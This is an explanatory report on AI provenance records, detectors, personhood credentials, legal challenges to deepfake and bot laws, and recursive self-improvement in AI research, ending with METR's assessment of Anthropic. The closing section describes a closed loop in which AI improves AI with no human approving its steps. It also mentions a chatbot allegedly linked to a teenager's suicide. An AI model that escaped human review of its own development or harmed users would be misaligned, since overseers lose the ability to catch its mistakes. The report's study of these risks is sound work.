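A provenance record accompanies a file and shows where it came from. The main standard is C2PA, which many camera makers, software companies and AI developers support. A camera or an image generator records what made the file and when, then computes a hash, a string of characters that would change if anyone altered the file. It signs the record and the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone edits the file without signing the edit, the check fails.

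A valid signature proves who signed the record and that nobody has changed the file since, but the picture can still mislead, because a genuine camera can photograph a staged scene or another screen. A missing record proves nothing, since files often lose their metadata when people save and share them. Records can also flag minor edits. Meta warns that if a photo editor uses AI just to change an image's size or colour, the file may carry a signal that makes it a candidate for labelling by Meta's systems.

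Signed records can mark real things, so they are more like banknotes than Dennett's scheme is. From 2028, California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, will require makers of new cameras and phones to offer such a record for real photographs. But a record that names the photographer or the place could expose people who need to stay anonymous, such as someone filming police violence. Under the EU code, companies should therefore leave private information out of the basic record.

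Some developers could instead log or fingerprint everything their system produces and check suspicious content against those records. The EU code treats this as optional. The method can work even after a file has lost its metadata, but it also means the company keeps a searchable trace of what its users made.

### Detectors

A detector doesn't need the cooperation of the AI's developer. It looks for statistical patterns in the text, or for suspicious behaviour such as unnatural typing or a thousand accounts posting in coordination. It can estimate the probability that an AI is responsible, but can't prove it.

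Detectors also misjudge some groups of people more often than others. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues gave seven detectors 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors classed 61% of them as AI-written. Detectors have improved since, but the problem is hard to remove completely, because someone writing carefully in a second language tends to choose common words, as language models do. Behavioural detectors can similarly mistake people who use screen readers or dictation software for bots. Checking whether private messages come from an AI also requires the platform to read them.

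### Personhood credentials

Personhood credentials let users prove to a website that they are real people, so the website doesn't have to detect machines. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed the idea under that name in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). They require that an issuer give each person only one credential and that nobody be able to trace what a person does with it, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records.

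In practice this could work as follows:

1. Someone proves to an issuer, perhaps a government office, that they are a real person who has not enrolled before.
2. The issuer signs a credential, which the person keeps on their phone.
3. When they join a website, the phone produces a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential, without revealing which one.
4. The phone also gives the website a pseudonym that works only there. If the person tries to open a second account, the same pseudonym appears, but two websites can't match their pseudonyms.

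The credential proves that a real person enrolled, but not that this person is writing the messages, because they could lend or sell the credential or let an AI use the account. It would still limit how many accounts one operator could run. Running a thousand would require the credentials of a thousand people, each of whom could report the scheme or lose access by taking part.

The best-known deployment is World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman. Its device photographs a person's irises, checks that the person has not enrolled before and issues a digital ID. More than ten million people have enrolled, some of them attracted by a payment in cryptocurrency. In March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered the company to stop collecting data there, and in 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the biometric data it gathered. The European Union has chosen government-backed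 identity wallets, which member states must offer by the end of 2026. These mainly prove who someone is, but they also support pseudonyms and could be the basis for a personhood credential.

People without documents or a suitable phone would have trouble enrolling, and others would refuse to give a company or a government their biometrics. Adler and colleagues also warn about the power of issuers and prefer to have several. That would weaken the limit of one credential per person, since someone could enrol with each issuer. China already has a simpler alternative, which requires users of many AI services to verify their real identity, but this gives up the anonymity that personhood credentials are supposed to protect.

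### Why a detector cannot convict anyone

Suppose that a social network has 100 million accounts, of which 2% are counterfeit people. Its detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags only 1% of real users. Then:

fakes flagged = 2,000,000 × 0.90 = 1,800,000

real people flagged = 98,000,000 × 0.01 = 980,000

About 35% of the flagged accounts belong to human beings. The detector is quite accurate, but real users outnumber fakes by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces a large number of mistakes. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

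| Assumption | Fakes flagged | Real people flagged | Humans among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,800,000 | 980,000 | 35% |
| Detector wrongly flags 2.4% of real users | 1,800,000 | 2,352,000 | 57% |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.1% of real users | 1,800,000 | 98,000 | 5% |
| Only 0.2% of accounts are fake | 180,000 | 998,000 | 85% |
| Flagged accounts take an independent second test, equally accurate | 1,620,000 | 9,800 | 0.6% |

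The 2.4% is the failure rate among the people Zhang and colleagues tested in person. The row with 0.2% shows that if a platform removes most of its fake accounts and keeps the same detector, most of the accounts it flags afterwards belong to real people.

A criminal court should therefore never treat a flag as proof. Harari's 20-year sentence would require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a one-in-three chance that the account's owner is human falls far short of that. Even a perfect detector wouldn't show most of what a prosecutor needs to prove, such as who ran the account and whether they meant to deceive anyone. A flag can justify looking for other evidence, like payment records, the developer's logs or instructions telling the model to pose as a widow.

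Platforms can act on weaker evidence than criminal courts, because suspending an account does less harm than imprisoning someone. But a law that punished platforms for every fake they missed, and not for real people they removed, would encourage them to delete all 2.78 million flagged accounts. A better law would require platforms to investigate flags, start with mild measures such as limiting an account's reach, and offer quick appeals decided by a person. If each review took ten minutes, checking every flagged account would take about 463,000 hours, or a year's work for some 230 people, which a network of that size could afford.

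The second test is the most promising option in the table, but only if it is independent of the first. Two detectors that flag stilted English will make the same mistakes about the same people. Asking flagged users for a personhood credential would be more independent, though if 5% of the real people flagged could not or would not provide one, 49,000 people would lose their accounts. China's "suspected" label is gentler than a suspension, but it would still mark 980,000 real people as possible machines.

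### Developer, deployer or platform?

The person who deploys a bot knows that it is a bot and could easily say so. This makes them the fairest target for criminal penalties, and they are the only party liable under California's 2018 law. But they can be very hard to find. A China Daily headline from July 2026, *Court holds users liable for generated content online*, reflects the same approach in China, where services must verify their users' identities. Elsewhere, investigators may have only an email address.

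Developers are fewer and easier to find than users, and they can build disclosure into a product before anyone misuses it. Regulators have mostly focused on developers, according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception. But if Dennett's strict liability applied to everything a user does with a model, a developer would be liable even for words that a fraudster copied out by hand, which no chatbot's design could prevent.

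The EU's new ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake sexual images of real people, suggests a more moderate standard. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks the ban if its system is meant to make such images, or if users could foreseeably and repeatedly make them and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A user is liable only for using the system to make such images.

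A law against counterfeit people could borrow this standard. A company that sells AI telephone agents would be liable if its product said it was human when a caller sincerely asked, unless the company had trained it to disclose that it is an AI and closed the accounts of customers who got around that training. The standard works less well for general models, because a novelist can legitimately have one write "I am a woman of forty", and the developer often can't see whether the sentence ends up in a novel or on a dating profile.

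Platforms can see where a message is posted, when the account opened, how often it posts and which other accounts behave like it. They can also remove the account, whoever is behind it. However, they usually can't be certain that an account is fake, which is a good reason to judge them by how they handle suspicious accounts instead of by how many fakes get through. The EU's Digital Services Act already takes a similar approach by requiring the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

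A dating site that fills its own pages with bots would be the easiest offender to punish, because it is both the platform and the deployer, and often the developer too. If a fraud ring runs its own model from abroad, the platform it uses may be the only party a court can reach.

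## Would bans on AI campaigning and fake people survive free speech law?

Free speech law is a serious obstacle to bans on AI campaigning and fake people in the United States, because both restrict speech and the first restricts speech about elections. Since August 2025, federal judges have struck down AI election laws in California and Hawaii. Minnesota's law is still in force, but no court has yet decided whether it is constitutional. American courts do not appear to have ruled on a ban on chatbots that canvass voters, or on whether California's 2018 bot law is valid.

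### How an American court would examine a ban

The First Amendment limits the government, not private companies. If OpenAI or Google chooses to refuse election work, as Suleyman wanted, there is no constitutional problem. If a legislature orders them to refuse, a court would ask roughly these questions:

1. Does the speech fall into one of the few unprotected categories, such as fraud or defamation?
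2. If not, does the law depend on content? It does if officials must look at the topic or message to know whether the law applies.
3. If so, does the law serve a compelling interest?
4. Is the law narrowly tailored? It fails if a less restrictive measure would work, if it covers a lot of harmless speech, or if it ignores other speech that does the same damage.

The last two questions make up strict scrutiny, and the government must prove its case on both. Laws that apply regardless of a message's content face an easier test.

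A ban on AI electioneering depends on content, because it would still let the same bot phone the same people to sell insurance. A state could avoid this by restricting automated calls on every subject. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down an exception that let collectors of government debt make automated calls to mobile phones, but left the general restriction in place, even for political calls. A federal appeals court had earlier struck down a South Carolina law that singled out political and commercial robocalls.

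Few laws pass strict scrutiny, but the Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place in *Burson v. Freeman* (1992). Tennessee could point to a long history of voter intimidation, and the restricted area was small, whereas a ban on canvassing bots would apply in every home in the state.

The persuasion experiments offer a state limited help in defending a canvassing ban, because the First Amendment protects changing voters' minds with arguments. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court also rejected restricting some people's speech to make other people's voices relatively louder. Courts do accept that protecting voters from confusion is a compelling interest. A state would do better to stress how many of the chatbots' claims were false than how many minds they changed, although false political speech also has considerable protection.

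### The leading cases

In 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The state fined her $100 for leaving out her name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down the law, reasoning that an author's decision to stay anonymous is a choice about content like any other. A bot label is less intrusive, because it reveals that a machine is speaking but not who runs it. *McIntyre* is a bigger threat to enforcement methods that make people identify themselves to prove they are human.

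*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) held that the government may not ban independent campaign spending just because the spender is a corporation. A state therefore could not defend a ban on AI campaigning just by saying that the words come from a company's software. But in the same case, eight of the nine justices upheld rules that make sponsors of political advertisements identify themselves, which is the best precedent for labelling AI advertisements.

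**False statements.** Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed to have won the Medal of Honor, which was then a federal crime. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down that law six to three, although the six disagreed about how strict the test should be. Lies can lose protection when they cause a legally recognised harm, as in fraud. Dennett's ban on counterfeit people requires no proof of harm, so it resembles the law that Alvarez broke. A ban on impersonating officials is more likely to survive, because the justices spoke approvingly of existing laws against it.

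**Compelled disclosure.** In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require plain factual information in commercial advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not too burdensome. Outside commerce, the Court has been much stricter. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), it struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors how much of their money had reached charities. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it ruled against notices that California required in pregnancy centres.

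However, the Court said in a footnote in *Riley* that a state may require professional fundraisers to disclose that status. "I am an AI" is closer to that disclosure than to the financial one the Court struck down, so the footnote may be the best argument for a bot disclosure law that also covers noncommercial speech. But the footnote was not necessary to the decision, and a later court could read it narrowly.

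Disclosure rules for AI developers have done better in court so far. A district court refused to block a California law that requires developers to disclose what is in their training data, and the state has asked the appeals court to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

### California's two laws

California passed two laws on election deepfakes in September 2024, after Governor Gavin Newsom objected to a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign video. Its maker, Christopher Kohls, had used AI to imitate her voice. AB 2839 targeted people who distribute deepfakes, and AB 2655 targeted large platforms. Kohls sued the day Newsom signed them, and the same court ruled against both laws on different grounds.

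In August 2025, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment. His opinion in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) found that the law discriminated in three ways. It applied only to certain election topics, punished fakes that could harm a candidate but not fakes that could help one, and treated candidates and broadcasters more leniently than people like Kohls.

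California compared AB 2839 to the rules on fraud and defamation. Mendez replied that fraud requires someone to rely on the lie and be harmed as a result, whereas AB 2839 required only that harm be "reasonably likely". The law also let anyone who received a deepfake sue, even over a repost.

He did accept that California had a compelling interest. The state had real examples, such as the robocalls in a fake Joe Biden voice that told people not to vote in New Hampshire's 2024 primary. The law failed on narrow tailoring because the state had not shown that existing privacy, copyright and defamation laws, fact-checking or public education would be inadequate. California's expert testified that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counter. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts.

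California had to prove that fact-checking would not work against a convincing fake released three days before an election. It failed to do so, but the ruling doesn't establish that fact-checking would work.

The law exempted labelled parody, but the label had to be so large that it could fill the whole screen. Mendez wrote that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke." He also suggested narrower laws that might survive. A state could punish false speech that actually causes voter interference or intimidation, punish demonstrably false statements about when, where and how to vote, or allow only harmed candidates to sue.

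A federal judge struck down AB 2655 under Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post. AB 2655 required platforms to remove some election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report and to label others. Judge Mendez ruled from the bench that federal law preempted, or overrode, the entire statute, as Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) reported. Section 230 bars state claims that treat a platform as the publisher of someone else's content. Mendez reasoned that removing a post is what publishers do and that adding a label is similar to editing, according to X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), which comes from one of the winning parties but quotes the ruling at length. He did not decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment.

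California has appealed that ruling. It argues that because the law requires platforms to remove or label whatever it covers, leaving them no discretion, it does not treat them as publishers. X Corp. answers that Section 230 forbids taking away a platform's editorial discretion. The other challengers also ask the appeals court to rule on the First Amendment, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page kept by Kohls's lawyers. The two sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026, and the case was still open that August.

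A defeat under Section 230 is less final than one under the First Amendment, because Congress could amend Section 230 or pass a federal takedown law. The immunity covers content that comes from someone else, so it probably would not protect an AI company from a law about what its own chatbot writes.

### Hawaii and Minnesota

Hawaii's law punished people who recklessly distributed deceptive deepfakes that risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted. One of the challengers, Dawn O'Brien, wanted to post an AI image of Donald Trump endorsing the state's governor, Josh Green, for re-election, hoping to put voters off Green. In January 2026, three days before the law was due to apply to that year's elections, Judge Shanlyn Park of the federal district court in Hawaii struck it down in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026).

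Park's reasoning is close to Mendez's. Park accepted that Hawaii had a compelling interest but found it had not shown that less restrictive measures or existing laws would fail. Unlike California's law, Hawaii's also covered fakes that helped a candidate. Park doubted that this would make the law neutral in practice, because candidates were unlikely to sue over fakes that helped them. Even-handed wording alone therefore can't solve the viewpoint problem. The legal scholar Clay Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomed the ruling as a victory for satire. Supporters see such laws as protection against impersonation, and the Campaign Legal Center defended California's on that basis in its *Kohls v. Bonta* brief.

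Minnesota's deepfake law has survived on procedural grounds. Kohls challenged it too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared his Harris video without a label. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, refused to block the law. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Chief Judge Colloton (2026) explained that Kohls had no standing to sue because he labels his videos as parody and the law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe. Franson had standing, but she had waited more than sixteen months to challenge the law and had voted for it. The court did not rule on whether the law violates the First Amendment.

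The trial judge in that case threw out a state expert's declaration about the dangers of deepfakes, which included some citations that ChatGPT had invented, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

In X Corp.'s separate challenge, the judge paused the constitutional claims in July 2025 but let the Section 230 claim proceed (Internet Cases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). That December, she denied X's request for an early ruling in its favor because the company had not shown that the law could harm it (Law360, *X Corp. v. Ellison*). According to FindLaw, users who spread deepfakes might face charges under the law, but the platform would not. The two Minnesota cases may now proceed together.

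xAI's delay in suing also helped Minnesota defend its 2026 ban on AI "nudification". The company sued five days before the ban took effect, and a judge refused to block the ban, reasoning in part that a company that feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner (Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026)).

Minnesota will probably struggle to defend its deepfake law when a court reaches the merits. In August 2026 the Eighth Circuit ruled against another Minnesota election law, unrelated to AI, that forbids knowingly false statements intended to stop someone from voting. The group Minnesota Voters Alliance wanted to keep arguing that felons on supervised release may not vote, although a state statute allows them to.

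In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, Judge Stras (2026) held that any regulation of false political speech faces strict scrutiny. The state could instead have told felons their voting rights. The law also covered too little, because it did not stop anyone from telling 16-year-olds that they could vote.

This casts doubt on one of Mendez's suggestions, a law against false statements about voting procedures. The dispute over felons was partly a matter of legal opinion, so the state could more easily defend punishing a fake message that gives the wrong election date. But the court's preference for answering false speech with true speech applies to both.

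Stras also objected to a provision that let judges forbid speech in advance if there was a "reasonable basis" to expect a violation. An order issued so close to an election might not be reviewed until after the vote. This is a problem for anyone who wants to stop a last-minute deepfake, because only a fast order would help.

### Whose speech is a chatbot's output?

Defenders of a ban could argue that free speech law doesn't apply because what a machine writes is not speech. A chatbot has no constitutional rights of its own, so the dispute is about whether its output counts as the developer's or user's speech, or as something listeners have a right to receive.

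Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson (2023) argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* that the First Amendment usually protects AI output, because developers make choices about what their models will say, users rely on the models to express themselves, and readers have their own interest in what the models produce. Peter Salib (2024) disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. He thinks no human is communicating through a model's answer, because the model can produce almost any text and its developer neither writes nor foresees that particular answer.

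The best-known court case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking with AI characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer killed himself in 2024. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. But she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court considered the question. The case is a weak precedent, and it concerned an allegedly dangerous product, not a law aimed at a political topic.

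The listener's right could matter more than either of the others. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign communist propaganda unless the addressee asked for it. The Court based its decision on the addressees' rights. A voter who asks an assistant to compare two candidates has a similar claim, even if neither the assistant nor its developer counts as a speaker.

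The dispute makes little difference for a campaign's canvassing bot. The campaign chooses the message and the audience, so it is the speaker, just as it would be if it printed leaflets. Salib's argument applies better to a dating-site bot that generates its own personality and its messages to each person, with no human opinion behind them.

In *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo treat bots as a way for people to express themselves, and warn that requiring every bot to identify itself could conflict with the First Amendment. Some art and comedy depends on the audience not being sure whether they are dealing with a bot. Enforcement is a larger worry, because an anonymous person accused of being a bot might have to reveal who they are to prove they aren't one. Lamo and Calo prefer rules aimed at particular harms and settings.

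Their warning fits the earlier example of a detector that flags 980,000 real people. A personhood credential could reduce the problem, but a court might still object if the government required people to get one before speaking anonymously.

### Europe's different starting point

The European Convention on Human Rights also protects political speech, but it allows restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society". Courts weigh the restriction against its purpose, which can include stopping rich groups from dominating debate. *Buckley* rules out that purpose in the United States.

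In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's ban on paid political advertising on television and radio by nine votes to eight. The ban applies all year round and counts campaigns to change the law as political. It stopped the group from running a television advertisement about the treatment of primates, which showed a girl in chains in an animal's cage.

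The majority noted that Parliament and the British courts had examined the ban unusually carefully. It also noted that the ban covered only paid advertising on the most powerful and expensive media, and that the group could still use newspapers, the internet, leaflets and broadcast discussion programmes. It reasoned that a case-by-case rule would have invited litigation and made officials decide which groups deserved airtime. The dissenting judges did not accept that a general ban on public interest groups was necessary.

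Some of this reasoning would also apply to a ban on canvassing bots. Campaigns could still send human volunteers and publish whatever they liked. Under a clear ban, officials would not have to judge whether each bot was fair. A legislature could also cite evidence that a conversation with AI persuades people more than a written message does.

The argument about money applies poorly to AI, because a chatbot costs much less than airtime and could help a small party with few volunteers. The majority also thought that the internet had less impact than broadcasting, and a voter can close a chat window. After such a close vote, a government would need a thorough legislative record and a narrow ban. A ban on every campaign use of AI would probably fail, because it would restrict speech in all media.

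### South Korea and Brazil

South Korea's Constitutional Court does not appear to have decided Open Net Korea's challenge to the 90-day deepfake ban. Its earlier rulings give the challengers some hope. In 2011 it held that an election law could not be used to forbid online campaigning for months before a vote. It struck down a rule in 2012 that required large websites to verify the real names of people who posted, and a similar rule in 2021 for comments on news sites during election campaigns. Like European courts, it asks whether a milder restriction would be enough. The deepfake ban is vulnerable because outside the 90 days the same statute allows deepfakes that are labeled.

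Brazil's Supreme Federal Court, which is separate from the electoral court that wrote the AI rules, does not seem to have ruled on whether those rules are constitutional either. The electoral court's decision on the Bolsonaro avatar interpreted the rules but did not decide whether they were valid. In 2018 the Supreme Federal Court struck down a law that stopped broadcasters from mocking candidates during campaigns, so a deepfake rule that covered obvious satire would be at risk. But the same court upheld the electoral court's 2022 rules for quickly removing election disinformation, which is a precedent in favor of the AI rules.

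Brazil's constitution protects free expression but expressly forbids anonymity. A rule requiring bots to identify themselves as bots, or even people to verify their identity, would therefore be much easier to defend there than under *McIntyre*.

### Which versions would stand?

In the United States, the five possible scopes for a ban on AI electioneering rank as follows, from most to least likely to survive:

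1. **Unlabelled AI advertising.** *Citizens United* supports short labels on paid advertisements by campaigns. The law would need to exempt satire and avoid labels that overwhelm the message.
2. **Deepfakes of candidates.** The California and Hawaii versions failed. A law limited to knowing deception that causes real injury, with suits only by the person depicted, has a fair chance, but it would add little to defamation law.
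3. **Chatbots that canvass voters.** A ban would probably fail, since honest persuasion is protected. Requiring consent for automated calls on any subject is much safer.
4. **Political answers from general assistants.** The ban would depend on topic and deprive voters of information they had asked for. Its slim chance rests on the unsettled question of whether AI output is speech.
5. **Any campaign use.** This is almost certain to fail. A candidate's speech is still the candidate's if AI helped to draft it, and the ban would cover uses that deceive nobody.

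Bans on counterfeit people do better overall, because states can aim them at deception instead of politics:

1. **Fake people used for fraud.** Fraud is unprotected, whether the fraudster uses AI or a typewriter.
2. **Undisclosed bots that deal with customers.** *Zauderer* allows factual disclosures in advertising, and a court would probably extend it to a company's sales bot.
3. **Undisclosed bots in politics.** This could go either way. The *Riley* footnote and the advertising rules in *Citizens United* favour disclosure, while *McIntyre* and *NIFLA* count against it. Requiring intent to deceive, as California does, makes a law easier to defend.
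4. **Any undisclosed bot.** This would cover art, jokes and harmless anonymous accounts, so it would probably be too broad.
5. **Humanlike AI, even if labelled.** Marcus's rule against chatbots saying "I" belongs here. It would dictate how a chatbot talks even when everyone knows what it is, which leaves the state with hardly any deception to prevent.

The ban on canvassing bots would be much more likely to survive a free speech challenge in Europe than in the United States, and a European duty to disclose bots would be fairly safe. An American legislature that wants to limit AI canvassing will probably have to settle for requiring consent and disclosure.

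## What is recursive self-improvement, and how much of it is happening?

AI campaign messages and fake people already exist, but full recursive self-improvement (RSI) is still a prediction. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that beats people at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so this machine could design a better one, which could design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The blog post *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) argues that this self-improvement loop is no longer a thought experiment.

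Good's argument doesn't show how fast this would happen, because each new machine might be harder to design than the last. He also started from a machine that already surpasses everyone, but AI has become useful for research well before reaching that point.

### Three stages

AI can take part in AI research to very different degrees:

1. **Assistance.** People decide what to study and do most of the work, and AI writes code or analyses results for them.
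2. **Automation under human direction.** AI proposes ideas, runs experiments and trains models. People set the goals and approve the important steps.
3. **A closed loop.** This is full RSI, with no person approving the steps.

The alarm about recursive self-improvement (RSI) applies only to the last two stages. In the first stage, progress still depends on how many hours human researchers have, and somebody usually understands why the new model differs from the old one. In the second, a laboratory can add researchers by running more copies of a model, so a better model directly produces more research. People may also start approving work faster than they can read it. By the third stage, nobody can notice a mistake before it is carried into the next model.

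These stages describe who does the work, not how fast it goes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Parker Whitfill, Tom Cunningham and seven other economists, defines a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one that AI can drive without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Full automation does not guarantee this, because progress could still slow if good ideas became scarce quickly enough. Research can also speed up a lot while people are still involved. METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, criticised Anthropic in May for overlooking that possibility in a risk report that focused on full automation.

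### A simple model of the loop

Whether the loop speeds up or runs down depends mostly on how quickly research gets harder. A simple model expresses this with one number, r, which is how many times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. "Software quality" here means how much useful AI a laboratory gets from a fixed amount of computing power. Suppose AI does all the research and supplies effort in proportion to its quality. Then:

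1. To double quality once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.
3. But the AI is now twice as good, so it supplies that effort twice as fast.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

If the first doubling takes six months, the next ones take:

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Complete doublings in two years |
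|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.8 months | 3.8 months | 3.0 months | 7 (128 times better) |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 4 (16 times better) |
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 10.9 months | 14.6 months | 2, and nearly a third |

If r is above 1, AI improves faster than new ideas get harder to find, so progress speeds up. Otherwise, when r is below 1, AI keeps improving but more and more slowly unless somebody adds people or chips. For r = 1.5, the doubling times add up to about 29 months, by which point the model predicts infinitely many doublings. This is impossible, so the model must fail before then, perhaps because r falls as the easier ideas run out.

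The assumption that AI supplies effort in proportion to its quality is also doubtful. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many copies of the same model, but twice as many mediocre researchers may not have twice as many good ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly argues that the loop depends on a strong connection between more efficient algorithms and the abilities needed to discover them.

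### Chips and experiments

The model so far leaves out experiments. AI researchers have to test promising ideas, often by training an AI model, and that takes chips. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) uses a standard economic assumption, called Cobb-Douglas, in which labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view.

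Under that assumption, if the number of chips stays fixed, research effort grows only with the square root of labour. AI that is twice as good supplies about 1.4 times as much effort, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. For r = 1.5, the first three doublings take 6, 6.7 and 7.6 months, so progress gradually slows instead of exploding as it did in the first table with the same r. The loop would speed up by itself only if r exceeded 2.

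That may be too pessimistic, since laboratories keep buying chips and better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. It could also be too optimistic. Under Cobb-Douglas, enough extra labour can make up for scarce chips, which may not be possible in practice. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their analysis, labour could readily substitute for computing power. In the other, which took into account that experiments at the frontier keep getting larger, the two were complements, so a shortage of chips would limit progress however many AI researchers a laboratory had. Because both results came from the same data, they give little basis for a confident forecast in either direction.

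*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot can quickly strip the lower branches, but further progress depends on a taller robot or on people with ladders. An early burst of AI discoveries could therefore lead people to overestimate how much AI will contribute later.

### Estimates of r

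Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, then at the research group Epoch AI, estimated it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition. For a 2025 model of an intelligence explosion, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. Each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last if r is 0.4, and about 60% as long if r is 3.6.

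Better data on language models would narrow this range, but the basic quantities are hard to measure. Epoch AI reports that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls severalfold each year, perhaps tenfold or more. Relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change these estimates by close to a factor of ten, and that uncertainty carries over to any estimate of r. These estimates also come from research done by people, and nobody has published one for a laboratory where AI does most of the research.

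### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the speed of AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

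The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Analysis | New rate compared with the old |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
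| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Faster progress is not in itself evidence that AI caused it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. On a simple reading of that guess, Anthropic would still be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. METR also thought that causes other than AI had helped start the acceleration in late 2025.

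AI progress has sped up before for reasons other than self-improvement. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of AI ability sped up when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers had used more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and had let models compute for longer. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

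The biggest weakness of METR's assessment is that the public can check little of it. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. The removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which someone would need to estimate r. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

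The index is also limited because it covers well-specified tasks, and benchmarks that are hard for Anthropic's models are running out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and saw a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new family of larger models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Although dprkay accepts that a jump alone cannot explain METR's data, on this reading AI is accelerating the work less than the headline figure suggests.

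Anthropic was more guarded in August, when it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of that report put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that AI plausibly caused. By November the company was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

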